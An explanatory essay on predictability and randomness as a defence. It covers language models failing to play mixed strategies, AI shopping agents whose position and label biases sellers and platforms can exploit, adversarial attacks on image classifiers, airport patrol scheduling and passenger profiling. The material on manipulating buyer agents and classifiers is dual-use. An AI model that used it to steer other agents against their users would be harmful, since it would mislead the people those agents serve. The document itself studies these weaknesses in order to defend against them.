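Foster used a version of matching pennies that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had tested on people in 2001. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Row wants to match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column wants to avoid a match. Each cell gives Row's prize in dollars, followed by Column's.

| | Left | Right |
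|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| **Bottom** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

At equilibrium, Row's mix has to make Column indifferent between Left and Right. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column earns on average 10p + 20(1 − p) from Left and 20p + 10(1 − p) from Right. These are equal only at p = 0.5, so Row should play Top half the time. Row's own prizes don't appear in the calculation, so the $80 prize doesn't affect Row's mix. It does affect Column's mix, because Column has to make Row indifferent between Top and Bottom, which requires playing Left one time in eight. Row then earns $18.75 on average and Column earns $15.00.

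Most people try for the big prize. In Goeree and Holt's experiment, 96% of those playing Row chose Top when the prize was this large. Foster gave the game to six models and let them reason before answering. They chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies.

If Row plays Top 96% of the time and Column knows it, Column's best response is always to play Right, which earns Column an average of 0.96 × 20 + 0.04 × 10 = $19.60. Row's average falls by $8.35, to 0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × 20 = $10.40. Column's gain is smaller, at $4.60, because the game isn't zero-sum.

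Column needs very little information to do this. If Column sees Row play once and assumes Row will do the same again, Column will choose the right reply 96% of the time and earn about $19.23 on average.

Foster read 48 replies from three of the models in full. In every reply, the model worked out an equilibrium mix, nearly always correctly, and then argued for a single action. In one, it noted that at equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

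Foster also ran the game with a top prize of only twice the base, which makes Top and Bottom equally attractive. The models chose Top about half the time, as they should at equilibrium, but they did so by nearly always choosing the action listed first in the prompt rather than by mixing. Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts. One model, Gemma 4, chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies as Row. Its overall frequencies looked like those of a fair coin, but an observer who also knew the order of the options could have predicted every choice.

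The prompts described a single game against "another participant" and included no instructions to randomize or to maximize earnings. A model told that its opponent had studied it might play differently. Foster also didn't test the largest commercial models.

### Choosing the odds and carrying them out

A player can fail at a mixed strategy by choosing the wrong probabilities or by failing to act on the right ones. To tell these failures apart, Foster gave the models a second task with no opponent and no prizes. Foster instructed them to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as 1/3, and another letter otherwise.

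When the two probabilities were unequal, the models almost always chose the more likely letter. Four of the six did so every time they reasoned before choosing, even when the less likely letter should have come up a third of the time. So even when a model has the right probabilities, it usually plays a pure strategy.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, had found the same thing in eight earlier models. When the models were asked to answer "1" with a probability of 49% and "0" otherwise, they answered "0" nearly every time. Raising the temperature of Gemini 2.5 Pro to its maximum of 2 made almost no difference, as one would expect if the model strongly favours one answer. An answer that scores 10 points above the other has a probability of 99.995% at a temperature of 1 and 99.3% at 2.

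When models can see their earlier answers, they vary them, but in a predictable way. Foster had each model make ten consecutive decisions with a record of its previous choices. When the stated probability was one half, five of the six models switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, so an opponent who assumed that one of these five would switch would usually be right. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would produce an even split in only about 12 of 48. Yang and Zhang saw models correct for earlier answers in a similar way when asked for several answers in one reply.

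The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant seems partly responsible for how predictable its choices are. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared versions of Llama 3.1 with and without this training. Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that read the model's probabilities for its next move and chose the best reply. The larger raw model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's assistant version of the same model won 17% and lost 67%. The assistants were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

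Most real opponents can't read a model's probabilities, so these results are worst cases. They also come from a single family of models, though Foster's results suggest that newer models have the same problem and that reasoning can make it worse. When asked to follow stated probabilities, Qwen3.8 missed them by an average of 9.1 percentage points when it answered immediately and 18.4 when it reasoned first.

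### What a source of random numbers changes

Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. To choose Top with probability 1/3, a model can request a number and choose Top if it is below 1/3. In the task with stated probabilities, the models used the tool almost every time, and their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less, which is about what sampling error alone would produce.

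In the game, the tool helped some models much more than others. To measure how exploitable each model was, Foster found the action that would have paid an opponent most against half of the model's replies to each prompt, then scored that action against the other half. In the table below, the shares of Top are for the game with the $80 prize and its equivalents at higher stakes. The opponent's gains are percentages of its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game.

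| Model | Top, no tool | Top, with tool | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 55.0% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 58.3% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 78.1% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4% | 73.7% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 52.8% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 99.0% | 24.1% | 11.1% |

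With the random-number tool, an opponent's gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero. The other four models remained exploitable, mostly because they didn't always use the tool. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of its decisions when the top prize was twice the base, but in only 7% when the prize was four or eight times the base. The models that gave up the tool did so when the top prize was large, which is also when an opponent could best predict them.

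Without the tool, Nemotron nearly always chose the first-listed action when it played Column, so an opponent playing Row who knew the order could match it almost every time. That opponent would win the $80 prize whenever Left came first.

Foster collected only ten replies to each prompt from the three commercial models, so the opponent saw just five before choosing its action. In the tests without the tool, it still gained between 16% and 26%. But it had an advantage that a real opponent might lack, because those five replies answered exactly the same prompt, with the same letters in the same order.

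If someone has worked out the right probabilities, Foster recommends giving them to the agent along with the tool. If the agent has to choose its own probabilities, its owner can check how often it makes each choice before relying on it.

### What sellers can learn about shopping agents

A shopping agent that always picks the best product for its user loses nothing by being predictable. Sellers can exploit it only if its choice also depends on things that don't matter to the user.

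*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) looked for such influences with a mock online shop called ACES. The shop showed eight products in two rows of four, and an agent chose one. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels to estimate how much each affected the choice.

All three models tested favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns: GPT-4.1 the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. If all eight products were identical, Claude would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time. Moving that product to the middle of the top row would make Claude choose it about five times as often. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top raised Claude's chance of choosing it as much as cutting its price by more than half. Telling the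 models to ignore position didn't remove the effect.

An "Overall Pick" label also raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it slightly. A platform that knows this can sell the positions and labels that make agents more likely to choose a product.

Sellers usually control only their own listings. Allouah and colleagues gave a second AI the sales figures from 200 trials and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. They then repeated the trials. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. In three-quarters of cases the new description made no significant difference, but the largest gain was 23.6 points.

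A product description that sways one model may have little effect on another. A new title for a mousepad raised its share by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, 5.3 with Claude and an insignificant 2.0 with Gemini, so the seller benefits from knowing which model its customers use. But a higher share doesn't show that the seller has exploited anyone, because the new title may have made the product's useful features easier to find.

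Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much more a seller could charge after adding one sentence to a listing. They showed an agent two matched products, added the sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. With GPT-4o, a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen a pair of headphones was worth 12.9% of the price, while a neutral sentence was worth 2.0%. At equal prices the agent almost always chose the product with the added sentence, whichever sentence it was, so a seller who had only watched those choices wouldn't have known which sentence could support a higher price.

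The same phrase can be worth much more with one model than with another. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% with GPT-4o and 1.6% with Claude Sonnet. Most of the models were already old at the time of the study, and Buecheler and colleagues warn against assuming that results for one model apply to another.

### The first offer and the platform's ranking

Some biases are common to many models, so a seller can exploit them without knowing which model it faces. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which AI agents bought meals or building work from businesses also run by AI. The buyer's agent could search for businesses, message them and accept one of their offers. Every model they tested chose the first offer it received between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third.

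A business that expects an agent to take the first offer it receives can win by replying faster, even if a rival would have made a better offer a moment later. Making the agent collect several offers before comparing them might help, though Bansal and colleagues didn't test this.

The order of the search results had little effect on the strongest models in this market, which seems to conflict with the ACES results. But agents in ACES chose directly from a page, while those in the simulated market contacted businesses and waited for offers, so the order in which offers arrived may have mattered more than the order of the list. A forecast of agents' choices based on one kind of shop may therefore be wrong for another.

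The effect on consumers depends on who exploits the biases. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a market with six sellers, a platform that ranked their products, and an AI buyer with biases like those in ACES. The platform and the sellers learned by trial and error which actions paid best, without communicating or needing to know that the buyer was biased.

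Affonso measured consumer surplus, which here means the quality of the chosen product minus its price, and compared it with the surplus in a market where the platform ranked products by quality and sellers didn't manipulate their descriptions.

| Who adapted to the buyer | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform and sellers | −37.1% |

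When only the sellers adapted, consumers gained because better products earned higher margins in the simulation, so their sellers could spend more on persuasive descriptions. As long as the platform ranked by quality, these descriptions drew the buyer towards good products. Once the platform learned to rank by what sellers paid, a seller of poor products could buy a place at the top, where a persuasive description works best.

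In a separate test, Affonso fixed the weight the platform gave to payments. The sellers' tactics still helped consumers when this weight was two-thirds, and harmed them only when the platform ignored quality completely. A platform could therefore protect consumers by ranking at least partly on quality, even if the buyer remained biased.

These results depend on the design of the simulation. The buyer was a formula Affonso had fitted to earlier measurements, not a live language model, and it never learned from bad purchases. Real sellers of poor products might also spend heavily on their descriptions. The simulation shows how the harm could arise, but its percentages aren't estimates for real markets.

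### Updates and shared models

A model update can suddenly make a seller's forecast of an AI agent's choices wrong. While Allouah and colleagues were running their study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official one. With the preview, a product's odds of selection were about 7% lower in the top row than in the bottom row, but with the official version they were about 80% higher. The best-selling office lamp changed, and one fitness watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, although the products were the same. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, which had no such update, behaved almost the same in late September 2025 as in early August.

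Until the model is updated, however, the same forecast works on everyone who uses it. Foster measured how often two separate conversations with the same model made the same choice. In the game with the largest top prize, two copies playing Row agreed 90% to 99% of the time, compared with 50% for two players who each mixed at equilibrium. With the random-number tool, agreement fell to about 50% for Haiku, Luna and Nemotron, but stayed at 98% for Gemma 4.

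It can be worth spending more to study a model that many people use than to study one person. Suppose studying a player costs $1,000 and earns the opponent an extra $4.60 a game, as in the example above. The study pays for itself after 218 games. Few people would play the same rival that often, so studying one person would usually lose money. But if thousands of people send the same model to play for them, the opponent can use what it learns from playing some of them against the rest.

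Affonso makes a similar argument about shopping. People who shop for themselves have different weaknesses, so a trick that works on some will fail on others, but a trick that works on an agent will work on everyone who uses it. This is probably too strong, because users can give the same agent different instructions. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents that the user was sensitive to price, the "Overall Pick" label lost nearly all its effect on Claude and GPT-4.1. Both still favoured the top row, though less than before.

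Defenders also benefit when many people use the same model. A developer who finds a bias can correct it for every user at once, which would not be possible with thousands of human shoppers. But the same update could introduce a new bias for all those users.

### Cars that always stop

An agent can avoid exploitation in the game of matching pennies by becoming less predictable. Driverless cars are a harder case, because a car that always stops for people keeps pedestrians safe but also lets anyone block it by stepping in front of it.

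Adam Millard-Ball, who studies urban planning, analysed this as a game of chicken in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). In chicken, two players head towards each other, and each wants the other to give way, but the worst result for both is if neither does. At a crossing, the pedestrian and the driver each want to go first, but both want to avoid a collision.

A little uncertainty about whether a car will stop can deter a pedestrian from crossing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pedestrian gains 1 by crossing immediately, gets 0 by waiting, and loses 1,000 if a car hits them. If the driver fails to stop with probability p, crossing is worth (1 − p) − 1,000p on average, which is above zero only if p is less than about one in a thousand. A pedestrian may therefore wait for a human driver who would almost certainly have stopped. If the car is certain to stop, p is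 zero, and the pedestrian should always cross.

Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians would be able to walk out in front of driverless cars with impunity. Pedestrians would save time and cross more safely, which could make city streets better for walking, but the cars could become slow and unattractive to passengers. Whether the cars' predictability does harm therefore depends partly on what the street is for.

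A mixed strategy would be a terrible solution. In this example, pedestrians would wait only if the car didn't stop for people in front of it at least once in every thousand encounters. A bluff wouldn't work for long, because people would notice that the car always stopped.

It is better to keep the car predictable, so that it still stops every time, and make blocking it less rewarding. If someone gains 1 by deliberately obstructing a car, a penalty of 3 with a 50% chance of being caught would be enough to deter them. However, the penalty must not apply to ordinary crossing, or it would discourage the people the rule is meant to protect.

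Millard-Ball's conclusion is a prediction from a model, and it assumes that pedestrians trust the cars. Pedestrians would have reason to be more careful if they couldn't tell which cars were driverless, or thought a car's sensors might miss them.

### Predictable military plans

Armed forces have long tried to forecast their enemies' plans by studying the enemies' doctrine and past operations. Those plans might be easier to forecast when an enemy uses AI to make them, if the AI tends to produce similar plans in similar situations.

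*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental planner from the US Army Research Laboratory. A commander describes the mission, and a language model with military doctrine in its prompt proposes courses of action within seconds. A simulation then scores each plan, adding 10 points for destroying an enemy unit or taking key terrain and subtracting 10 for losing a friendly unit or having one retreat.

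Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, mainly worries that commanders will trust these scores too much. In the simulation, the planner knows where every unit is and actions have clear effects, while real commanders face false reports, confusion and enemies who adapt. Gallitelli compares the scores to the body counts that misled American leaders in Vietnam.

The same features might also help an enemy. Gallitelli considers it an advantage that doctrine in the prompt makes plans more consistent and less dependent on the person planning. But an enemy who knew the doctrine and the scoring rules could build a similar planner as a surrogate model, give it their best guess about the situation, and prepare for the plans that scored highest.

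Predicting plans this way may also not work well. The enemy would have to guess what the commander had told the planner, and small differences could lead to a different plan. COA-GPT can also produce dozens of plans for the same situation, and a human commander chooses among them, so even an enemy who could predict the whole list might not know which plan to expect.

The experimental evidence that Gallitelli cites concerns a different weakness, which is that a fixed plan can't respond to events. In tests based on the strategy game StarCraft II, COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start and couldn't change it afterwards. It lost more friendly units than methods that kept updating their orders. Nobody in the tests was trying to forecast its plan.

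The argument that AI will make military plans easier to predict is therefore plausible but untested here. Gallitelli recommends live exercises in which both sides use AI planners. These exercises could test the argument directly if each side recorded its forecast of the other's plan before the fighting began, and the organizers then checked whether those forecasts were more accurate than forecasts of plans made by human staffs.

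## Randomness as a defence

Several of the agents in Foster's tests became much harder to exploit once they could draw random numbers, even though the opponent had measured how often they made each choice. Police forces and developers of image classifiers use randomness in the same way. The defender publishes the probabilities, or assumes that the adversary will find them out. Only the individual draws have to stay secret, and only until the adversary has acted. If the defender has chosen the probabilities well, the adversary gains nothing by knowing them, as the minimax theorem guarantees for zero-sum games.

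### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

Los Angeles International Airport has more entrance roads than its police can guard. According to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010), they used to run one checkpoint a day and move it along a fixed, repeating sequence of roads. Anyone who watched long enough could work out which road came next. In *LAX goes reliably random*, a 2008 news article in Route Fifty, a senior police official estimated that terrorists can spend 18 to 36 months watching a target.

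In August 2007, the police began scheduling road checkpoints with ARMOR, a program from the University of Southern California that draws them at random. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) explains how the program sets the probabilities. The police commit to a mix of checkpoints, and the program assumes that attackers know this mix and attack where they would gain most. It needs an estimate of what each side would gain or lose for every pairing of a checkpoint with an attack. These gains and losses depend on the damage an attack by that road could do, the chance of spotting the attacker in the road's traffic, and the type of attacker. ARMOR then finds the mix that gives the police the best result, given how attackers would respond to it.

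An example with invented numbers shows how the value of each target affects how often to guard it. Suppose there are two roads and one checkpoint, which stops any attack on its road. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker on road A and 1 on road B. If the police check road A with probability p and road B the rest of the time, the attacker expects 3(1 − p) from road A and p from road B. These are equal at p = 0.75, where the attacker expects 0.75 from either road. If the police split their time evenly, the attacker would choose road A and expect 1.5. If they always guarded road A, the attacker would choose road B and get 1.

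Pita and colleagues describe a case with two checkpoints and three roads, two of them much more important than the third. A likely mix would guard the two important roads together 70% of the time and pair each of them with the third road 15% of the time. Each important road would then have a checkpoint 85% of the time and the third road 30%. Officers can override the schedule, but if they do so often, they change the probabilities and lose the benefit of the calculation. ARMOR therefore warns them when they force an unlikely choice or forbid a likely one.

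The evidence that ARMOR made the airport safer is weak. Pita and colleagues calculated that three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR would do better than six that chose terminals with equal probability. But Pita and colleagues scored both schedules with the payoffs that ARMOR uses to choose its schedule, so the comparison was bound to favour ARMOR. Taylor and colleagues, who include some of ARMOR's developers, also tested its schedules in a laboratory game in which people tried to steal pirates' treasure. ARMOR's schedules beat evenly random ones whether or not the players could observe the defence beforehand.

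In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up guns, including 22 in one car. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging but not conclusive, since nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints or how many attacks the patrols deterred. The police had also received more money and were running several checkpoints a day instead of one, so they might have found more guns under the old system too.

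### A trial with drink-driving checkpoints

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Rajasthan provides much stronger evidence, though it concerns drunk drivers. Researchers had 123 police stations run evening checkpoints and compared them with 60 others, according to J-PAL's summary, *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*. Some of the 123 always used the place their chief considered best for catching drunk drivers, on the same day each week, while others chose at random among the chief's three best places.

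The surprise checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 29% and deaths by 30%, while the fixed ones had no effect. Police caught fewer drunk drivers per night at the fixed checkpoints over time, which suggests that drivers learned to avoid them. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the trial, reports smaller reductions of 17% and 25%. Its abstract attributes these to the surprise checkpoints, but its introduction, like J-PAL, attributes them to both kinds together. The paper also reports no significant effect from the fixed checkpoints.

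No station moved its checkpoint among three roads on a published timetable, so the trial can't separate the benefit of surprise from the benefit of covering more roads. It also doesn't show that police should treat all roads equally. Banerjee and colleagues used the results to model how drivers learn. They estimate that if drivers had known from the start how intense and long the campaign would be, the police should have put 90% of checkpoints on the drivers' preferred road and stopped after 20 days.

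### Random search or a secret profile

*Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) argues that when guards can search only a few people thoroughly, choosing the most suspicious can work less well than choosing at random, even if the profile that defines suspicion stays secret. The paper studies CAPS, which US airports had used since 1999 to compare passengers' records with a secret profile and flag those with the highest scores for extra checks.

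Passengers could tell when guards gave them extra attention. A terrorist group could therefore send its members on harmless trips and later assign the attack to someone the system had never flagged. The group wouldn't need to know what was in the profile. This wouldn't work against random searches, because a passenger's past trips don't predict whether they will be searched on the next one.

Chakrabarti and Strauss assume that an airport can search 8% of passengers thoroughly. They arbitrarily assume that a thorough search catches 75% of armed attackers and ordinary screening catches 25%. If the airport chooses all 8% at random, it catches

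0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 29% of attackers.

With the profile, it chooses 6% of passengers by score and only 2% at random. An attacker whom the profile never flags faces only the random searches, so the airport catches

0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.25 = 26%.

In practice, a few test trips can't prove that the profile will never flag someone, because the system ranks passengers against others on the same flight. Chakrabarti and Strauss therefore simulated the process with 75 other passengers on each test flight. They tried several distributions of scores, all with terrorists scoring higher on average, and simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of distribution and number of test trips. The profile did worse than random search when the group required four unflagged trips before an attack, and it was useless when the group required six. This was true even when terrorists averaged 70 points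 out of 100 and everyone else averaged 20.

The profile loses only three percentage points against attackers who test it, and it could gain far more against those who don't. By the same formula, a profile that flagged half the attackers would catch 51% of them. The profile's value therefore depends on how many attackers test it and what they do with the results.

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, point out that a test can also discourage an attack. They imagine a lone terrorist who will attack only with at least a 25% chance of success. Ordinary screening catches 20% of attackers, a thorough search catches 85%, and the profile has a 60% chance of flagging this person for the thorough search. Without a test, the chance of success is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 41%, so the terrorist attacks. If a test shows that the profile flags them,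 the terrorist gives up, because the chance of success is then only 15%. The terrorist attacks only in the other 40% of cases, so the overall chance of success falls to 0.4 × 0.80 = 32%.

This example depends on the terrorist working alone. If a group has two members and the profile flags each independently, at least one will pass the test 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time, and the chance of a successful attack rises to 51%. Chakrabarti and Strauss assume that the group never runs out of new members. Martonosi and Barnett doubt this. They also doubt that the flags are independent, since intelligence services may know that the members are connected.

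Chakrabarti and Strauss conclude that airports should improve the ordinary screening that everyone goes through. If that screening caught 40% of attackers instead of 25%, their random system would catch 43% overall instead of 29%. This gain is much larger than the difference between random search and the profile. Martonosi and Barnett's model suggests that better ordinary screening might also help more than a better profile, but they don't go as far as recommending it because nobody knows the real detection rates.

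Random searches deter only people who would rather not attack at all than attack and fail. In *Fighting Terror with Uncertainty*, a blog post written after a man tried to blow up a flight to Detroit on Christmas Day 2009, Blaze argues that random searches can even favour terrorists. Occasional checks deter tax cheats and fare dodgers because the penalties are high. But a group willing to sacrifice its members may benefit even when guards catch one, because the authorities then have to worry that others will get through. They may have to ground all flights, which causes much of the disruption the group wanted. Pita and colleagues also recognize that captured attackers may gain from the publicity. ARMOR's payoffs can include this, but no set of search probabilities will deter someone who prefers even a failed attack to none.

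Blaze would instead work out what someone needs to bring down a plane and reliably check every passenger for it. Other safeguards can then depend on that check. For example, a safe that resists burglars for 15 minutes is good enough if its alarm brings the police within 14, but if the safe held out for a random length of time, its owner couldn't know how quickly the police had to arrive.

### Randomised classifiers

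A developer can randomise a classifier by training several models and picking one at random for each input. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that for any deterministic classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same input, some mixture of models does better against the worst possible attack.

The proof starts with any deterministic classifier, h₁. The best attack on it pushes inputs near its decision boundary to the wrong side. The defender chooses a second classifier, h₂, that does as well as possible against this attack. To correct for the push, h₂ gives inputs close to the boundary the opposite label from h₁, so an attack that fools h₁ there fails against h₂. The defender uses h₁ with probability α, and h₂ otherwise. The attacker can also aim at h₂, but those attacks work only when the defender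 draws h₂. Pinot and colleagues show that if α is high enough, the mixture prevents more mistakes than it adds.

In a small diagram illustrating this, eight attacks succeed against the original classifier and seven succeed after adversarial training. With an even mixture of the two classifiers, two attacks always succeed, while six old ones and three new ones succeed half the time. On average, 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 attacks succeed.

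The theorem applies to classifiers with two classes. The attacker knows both models and the value of α, but not which model the defender will draw. The attacker doesn't randomise the attack. Changing an input incurs a small penalty, so the attacker leaves alone any input it can't push over the boundary. The theorem compares average error rates, and the improvement may be small.

Pinot and colleagues also tested a mixture on CIFAR-10 photographs, allowing the attacker to change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The mixture used an adversarially trained model 80% of the time and a second model, trained on attacks against the first, 20% of the time. Against an attacker who knew these exact probabilities, it classified 55% of the photographs correctly, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Pinot and colleagues warn that the method is not guaranteed to withstand better attacks.

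*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives the more modest guarantee that a random mixture is at least as robust as its least robust member. But a deterministic classifier that averages its members' scores can be less robust than any of them.

### Whether the randomness is what helps

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that developers should avoid randomness where they can. They studied three published defences that add random noise to a picture before classifying it. One, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies and takes a majority vote. The other two use a generative model to clean up the noisy picture, which can remove the attacker's changes along with the noise. Lucas and colleagues made each defence deterministic by using the same noise every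 time, then attacked both the random and deterministic versions with full knowledge of how they worked.

Fixing the noise made no difference to randomised smoothing once it used about five copies of each picture, compared with the 100 its designers used. It also made almost no difference to one of the cleaning methods. The other cleaning method, which used a diffusion model, classified 88% of attacked pictures correctly with random noise and 67% with fixed noise. Alternating between two noise patterns raised this to 83%, and using three matched the result with random noise. Most of the protection came from the voting and cleaning, though randomness seemed to help the diffusion defence.

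*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) suggests how to interpret that difference. It counts robustness as genuine if it remains when the attack and the test use the same noise, and attributes the rest to the difficulty of finding an attack when the noise keeps changing. By this measure, 67 of the diffusion defence's 88 points are genuine, and an attacker with a better search method might overcome the other 21. Lucas and colleagues describe an earlier defence that randomly transformed pictures and looked strong until attackers included the same transformations in their own calculations.

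These results are consistent with Pinot and colleagues' theorem. The theorem concerns a mixture of two classifiers chosen to have different weaknesses, while the noise defences use a single classifier whose weaknesses may hardly depend on the noise. Randomness protects against an attack only to the extent that the attack would fail against some of the possible draws.

Geary and Gouk's *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) supports randomising in strategic classification, the study of decision rules applied to people who change their features once they know the rule. In their setting, people know the probability of each rule but not which one they will face. The best random mixture is never worse than the best single rule, because a single rule is a mixture that uses that rule every time. Geary and Gouk also give conditions under which a mixture is strictly better.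 On three datasets, even mixtures of two decision trees beat the best deterministic rule when it was neither very easy nor very hard for people to change their features.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker facing a randomised defence can send the same input again and hope for a better draw. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

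1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

With 14 attempts, the attacker has a better than even chance of success. Lucas and colleagues saw the effect of repeated attempts when they sent the same pictures many times to a classifier that used randomised smoothing. When the classifier used fresh noise each time, it was less likely to get every answer right the more often they repeated the pictures. A version with fixed noise gave the same answer every time.

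Fixing the noise doesn't reduce an attacker's average number of successes. Suppose the developer draws the noise once and keeps it, and the attacker's input has a 5% chance of beating that draw. If the attacker submits the input 50 times, it will succeed either every time or never, with an average of 2.5 successes. Drawing new noise for each attempt gives the same average, but makes at least one success very likely and 50 successes practically impossible.

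Fresh draws therefore suit a defender who wants to avoid very large losses and can tolerate small ones, such as a shop facing many minor frauds. Fixed draws are better if a single success would be a disaster, but only if the attacker can't try other inputs until one works. With a fixed draw, an attacker who finds an input that works can also keep using it or share it.

Repeated attempts are much less dangerous if a failed attempt can end the attack, for example because guards arrest the attacker or a website closes their account. The table shows the chance of at least one success when each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding.

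| Maximum number of attempts | Failures have no consequences | Each failure has a 20% chance of ending the attack | The first failure ends the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 21% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 21% | 5% |

Cost also limits the number of attempts. An attacker with a 5% chance of success profits on average only if a success is worth more than 20 times the cost of an attempt. Randomness therefore works best when attempts are few, expensive or likely to be detected. A smuggler risks prison at every airport checkpoint, but someone who sends pictures to an online classifier may risk nothing. The classifier's operator can discourage repeated attempts by charging for queries, limiting their number or closing suspicious accounts.

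Randomness can slow down a black-box attacker, who has to learn from the classifier's answers, even when queries are easy to make. Lucas and colleagues accept this, and their advice is mainly about defences against attackers with full knowledge.

### What randomising costs

A randomised rule can treat identical cases differently. Under Geary and Gouk's scheme, for example, a bank could approve one loan application and reject another exactly like it. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) argues that a classifier should always give the same input the same label in critical decisions. It proposes drawing a fixed set of random numbers in advance and taking a majority vote over the resulting classifiers. With enough draws, this vote is likely to be almost as robust as the randomised original.

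Random selection can also make treatment more equal by removing favouritism. ARMOR took away much of the Los Angeles officers' freedom to choose which cars to search. Route Fifty reports that airport employees, who weren't used to being searched, were then searched more often.

Randomness also makes results harder to reproduce. Someone investigating a wrong decision may not be able to repeat it unless the operator recorded the random draw, and the record must not help anyone predict future draws. According to Lucas and colleagues, randomness makes defences harder to test, because evaluators often have to design a new attack for each kind of randomness. A weak defence can then look strong because nobody has found the right attack. They recommend that anyone who publishes a randomised defence also test a deterministic version of it.

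A defender who randomises sometimes has to choose an action that would be worse if nobody were trying to exploit the choice. The surprise checkpoints in Rajasthan were often on roads where the police chief expected to catch fewer drunk drivers, but they were worthwhile because drivers avoided the fixed checkpoints. Randomness can also make classifiers less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) lists randomised smoothing as one of the two main approaches to robustness, but warns that beyond simple linear classifiers, enough noise to remove the weak spots also causes many errors.

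Pinot and colleagues' mixture classified 80% of untampered photographs correctly, compared with 83% for adversarial training alone. On attacked photographs, the mixture was more accurate by 13 percentage points. If all mistakes are equally bad, the mixture is therefore worth using only when attackers have tampered with more than about 19% of the photographs.

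## Secrecy as a defence

The Los Angeles airport police could let terrorists learn how often they guarded each road, as long as nobody knew where the next checkpoint would be. Developers of AI systems often try to hide much more, including the training data, the parameters and the instructions they give a chatbot. The case for hiding them has three premises:

- An adversary who knows more about a system can forecast it better.
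- Secrecy denies the adversary that knowledge, or at least delays it.
- The delay is worth what secrecy costs.

Attacks on image classifiers are good evidence that attackers predict a system better when they know more about it. Attacks that make small pixel changes succeed far more often when the attacker has the target's parameters than when the attacker has only a surrogate model.

However, knowing how a system works helps an attacker only if the system has a weakness to exploit, and some attackers can succeed without that knowledge. An opponent gains nothing by learning that a coin is fair, and terrorists might get past a secret passenger profile by making a few test trips. Knowing the training data also helps much less than knowing the parameters, so hiding only the data protects a system less than hiding the parameters would. Most of Katzir and Elovici's attacks on neural networks failed,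 even though the attacker knew the data, the design and the learning algorithm.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The classic argument against relying on secrecy comes from cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. One is that the system must not require secrecy, so that its capture by the enemy does no harm. Another concerns the key, a short secret, such as a word, that determines how the system scrambles a message. Users must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

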